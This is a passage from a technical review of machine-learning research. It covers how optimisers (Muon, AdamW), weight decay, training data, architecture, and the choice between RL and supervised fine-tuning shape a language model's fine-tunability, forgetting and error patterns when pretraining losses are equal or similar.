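| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row shows how well a classifier does when its inputs are the correct probabilities rather than coming from a trained network. These probabilities have the best possible loss but give the worst results. The features that help with later tasks are therefore in the hidden layers and can't all be recovered from the predictions.

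Nobody would use the harmful objective in practice, so the comparison proves only that a worse solution exists at almost the same loss. Two other results are closer to ordinary training. Accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models did 2.0% to 6.9% better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness. Even a perfect model can't predict the next token with certainty, so the gradients from small batches never vanish and keep moving the weights. They prove that with SGD and a very small learning rate, this movement carries the weights along the set of equally good solutions, towards those where the loss has less total curvature. As this predicts, the model trained with the harmful objective had more than twice the curvature of the ordinary one (19.3 compared with 8.0). But they trained their transformers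 with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the link between curvature and accuracy is only a correlation. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a study of fine-tuning on four commercial datasets, found that at equal loss, flatness didn't reliably improve predictions of quality.

Liu and colleagues also used only artificial text. In 2022 it was too expensive to bring a model close to the lowest possible loss on real text, so they could not test whether the choices developers actually make have the same effect there.

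### Pretraining with Muon or AdamW

Developers choose between AdamW, long the standard optimiser for pretraining, and Muon, which usually reaches a given loss with less computation. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether Muon's advantage persists after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters in nearly 600 runs, then fine-tuned them in 29,000 runs on four datasets covering mathematics, instructions and music.

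The loss on the new dataset measures learning, and the loss on held-out pretraining text measures forgetting. A higher learning rate in fine-tuning usually increases both learning and forgetting, so each pretrained model has a curve of best available trade-offs. The fine-tuning gap is the average distance between the AdamW and Muon curves.

Muon had the better curve when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW's was better when there was enough. The table shows the smallest number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW had the better curve.

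| Parameters | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (maths) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and data budget, by 0.03 to 0.20 nats for 60-million-parameter models with 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. AdamW therefore did better at large budgets despite starting from a worse loss, which is stronger evidence against judging optimisers by pretraining loss than if the losses had been equal. The outcome at equal loss is less clear. Stopping Muon earlier could match the losses, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that longer pretraining itself makes models harder to fine-tune, so the shorter run might also reduce Muon's forgetting.

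A test with random noise gives a more tangible idea of the effect's size than the distance between two loss curves, which is hard to translate into task performance. Li and colleagues added noise to the pretrained weights and found that raising the loss by a given amount took about 1.4 times as much noise in the AdamW models as in the Muon models (the median over 36 combinations of model size and data budget).

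The reversal also still occurred under most attempts to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. Mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data moved it from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter on two datasets, but AdamW still did better at large budgets. Penalising changes to the weights that matter most for pretraining had a similar effect, except on StackMathQA, where Muon was ahead again at the largest budget.

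Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how securely a model's top answer beats the alternatives. For each token, they take the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score, and divide it by the standard deviation κ of the wrong scores. If this margin-to-spread ratio is ρ, and noise of standard deviation σ disturbs every score, the expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

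ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²)

When σ equals κ, this guarantees 89% for a ratio of 5 and 68% for a ratio of 2.5. In the language models, Muon had the larger ratio at small data budgets and AdamW at large ones, as in the fine-tuning results. Across 72 pretrained models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of noise a model could tolerate.

The theory behind this explanation covers one training step of a simple memory that links pairs of random vectors, and it compares Muon with gradient descent rather than AdamW. With enough data, gradient descent's ratio approaches 3π/8, or about 1.18, times Muon's. But when a simplified AdamW step replaced gradient descent, its ratio stayed below Muon's at every budget tested, so the theorem doesn't yet explain why AdamW itself overtakes Muon.

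AdamW would be the better choice for almost any large model that people intend to fine-tune if the trend in the table continued, but that is a long extrapolation. Only the 60-million-parameter models were trained on as many as 2,560 tokens per parameter, and the largest models were trained on no more than 40. Developers have used Muon or variants of it to pretrain models with up to a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, but nobody has published the same comparison at that size.

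A lower loss may also fail to improve task accuracy before any fine-tuning. In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) trained two 130-million-parameter copies of Mamba-2 on 50 billion tokens each. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary instead of using attention. The copy trained with Muon on its output projections had a held-out loss of 2.885, compared with 2.903 for the copy trained with AdamW alone. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 42.0% with Muon and 41.7% with AdamW. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, AdamW did better, with 27.6% against 25.5%. Each recipe was run only once, and models this small score close to chance on some of the tasks, so the results show no advantage for Muon in task accuracy but don't rule one out.

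### Changing the optimiser for fine-tuning

The pretraining optimiser also affects which optimiser works best for fine-tuning. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) after fine-tuning as a fraction of its value before. Lower is better.

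| | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuned with Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |

Each model did best when fine-tuned with the same optimiser used to pretrain it. Analysing the differences as a factorial design gives an interaction of 0.008, larger than the separate effect of the pretraining optimiser (0.0065) or the fine-tuning optimiser (0.0035). The better optimiser for fine-tuning therefore depends on which one was used for pretraining.

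In larger models, fine-tuning with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining can reduce accuracy. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with Adam, and found that accuracy on mathematics was 61.7% with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Accuracy on commonsense questions did not differ. The gap in mathematics disappeared with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to each matrix, and accuracy was 59.6% with either optimiser. Qu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched optimiser damages knowledge gained in pretraining, and that smaller updates limit the damage.

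Other evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues agree that models pretrained with AdamW do better when fine-tuned with AdamW, but they found no consistent winner for models pretrained with Muon. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned existing Qwen3 and Llama models and found that Muon reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW on all four datasets. Muon matched AdamW on task quality and did less damage to general instruction-following. However, they set Muon's learning rate to about a third of AdamW's and used LoRA in most of their experiments. Either choice could have kept the updates small enough to avoid the mismatch.

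### Weight decay in pretraining

Earlier experiments gave little evidence that weight decay changes a network's answers when compared with equally accurate networks. In language models, however, it seems to affect how well the model learns in later training. A model that sees most of its text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so developers use weight decay mainly to keep training stable, and commonly set it to 0.1.

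In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table compares the weight decay strength that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average result on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
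|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row comes closest to a comparison at equal loss. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss only from 2.609 to 2.621, yet the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Even a weight decay of 1.0, which raised the loss to 2.706, gave better results than 0.1. However, a value of 10 badly damaged pretraining.

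Lower loss still tended to go with better results. Han and colleagues had at most ten models in each group, so the strength of that relationship is uncertain, but the exceptions show that the model with the lowest loss isn't always the best starting point.

Stronger weight decay could make a language model easier to adapt for several reasons. Linear classifiers could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the hidden layers of models trained with stronger weight decay. These models also had a smaller gap between training and held-out loss. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, so attention depended on fewer independent patterns. The experiments don't separate these possible explanations.

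These differences appear after fine-tuning, so the new training didn't simply overwrite the effect of the old. In the image results, by contrast, almost all the differences between loss functions disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks. Han and colleagues measured only how well the models learned the new tasks, however, not how much they forgot.

### Architecture, optimiser settings and data

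The largest comparison of these factors before fine-tuning gives most of the credit to the data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one they compared its loss on one dataset with its loss on another. As training continues, both losses fall, and the points trace a curve of the form

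L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest values they could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. If a new architecture only speeds up learning, its checkpoints lie further along the same curve. If it changes how the model generalises from one kind of text to another, they form a new curve.

Changing the pretraining data clearly changed the curves, but switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a state-space model, had little effect. Changing the model's size or how much text it could read at once also had little effect. The effect of the data is visible in four of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. The pretraining datasets included FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and C4, a broader sample of the web.

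| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but their average losses on the tasks differ by 0.74. Changing the architecture makes a difference of only 0.16 with FineWeb-Edu and 0.03 with C4. But most of the 0.74 comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the loss was 2.24 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 after training on C4. Without MMLU, the average difference between the datasets would be about 0.15, roughly as large as the difference between architectures on FineWeb-Edu.

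Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that optimiser settings had a negligible effect, which seems to contradict the results on Muon and weight decay. But their experiments hardly tested the optimiser. They compared two learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, and weight decay of 0.033 and 0.1, both below the values that helped in Han and colleagues' experiments. They left out runs with plain Adam because most failed to converge, and they didn't try Muon. They also measured performance without fine-tuning, whereas the effects of Muon and stronger weight decay appeared after fine-tuning.

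Llama and Mamba may have learned different functions even when their losses are equal. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases, but they leave open whether the models behave alike.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually choose between two training objectives or use them one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers that someone has collected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The two losses look alike:

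- supervised: −log π(y|x), with the answer y taken from the examples
- reinforcement: −A(x, y) log π(y|x), with the answer y written by the model

Here x is the prompt, π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the answer y, and A is positive for answers that score above average and negative for those below.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning make a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell,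 most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Two models can therefore perform equally well on the task they were trained for and still differ considerably on other tasks.

Reinforcement learning can change a model less than supervised training does because it trains the model on its own answers rather than on supplied examples. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and the original model answers A 40% of the time, B 10%, and a wrong answer 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards both right answers, so in the ideal case the model keeps giving A four times as often as B and ends with about 79% A, 20% B and 1% wrong. If the supervised examples all happen to use B, the model might end with 1% A, 98% B and 1% wrong. Both models are 99% accurate, but the supervised one has moved much further from the original model.

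The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. It is

Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y)/π(y)]

where π₀ is the original model and the sum runs over the possible answers. In the example it is 1.6 after reinforcement learning and 3.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting whichever method they used. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning leads to the successful solution with the smallest KL divergence. This is another implicit bias, since nothing in the loss asks the model to stay close to the original.

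The comparison changes the data along with the objective. The supervised model trained on collected answers and the reinforcement learning model on its own, so the loss formula might have nothing to do with the result. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the digit experiment, where any digit of the same parity as the one shown counted as correct. When they used supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In another check, supervised training on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

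The objection is therefore largely right about the loss formula. The advantage comes from the answers the model learns from, and a supervised loss can produce it with suitable examples. Attributing the advantage to data alone would still be misleading, because in reinforcement learning the training procedure generates the data, and the model's own output probabilities determine which answers it samples and can learn from.

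*RL's Razor* also discusses a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without penalties for wrong answers, some using the model's own answers and some using fixed ones. The methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong answers.

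Training length, like the choice of objective, affects how much a model forgets at equal task quality. O'Neill and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning for more than about two passes through the data didn't improve task quality but made the models worse at following general instructions.

### The same mistakes from different companies

Recent studies find that language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, despite the many choices that can change a model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If the fifteen models made independent mistakes and each were only 75% accurate,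 a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models' errors and cites earlier research that found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation between models. Shared outcomes raise such correlations for people too, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions.

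The overlap has practical effects. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions. They simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

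Shared training data is a natural explanation. Companies draw on much of the same public web text, and results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that data can affect a model's performance across tasks more than its architecture does. But none of these studies measured how much training data the models had in common. Kim and colleagues recorded other characteristics, such as company, size and accuracy, but these explained only a third to three fifths of the variation in how similar two models' mistakes were.

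Accuracy is another possible explanation, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly those with a tempting wrong option or a mistaken official answer. Good models could agree on such questions even if they were trained on entirely different text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train one group of models on separate collections of text and another group on the same collection, bring all the models to the same accuracy, and compare how often models within each group choose the same wrong answer.
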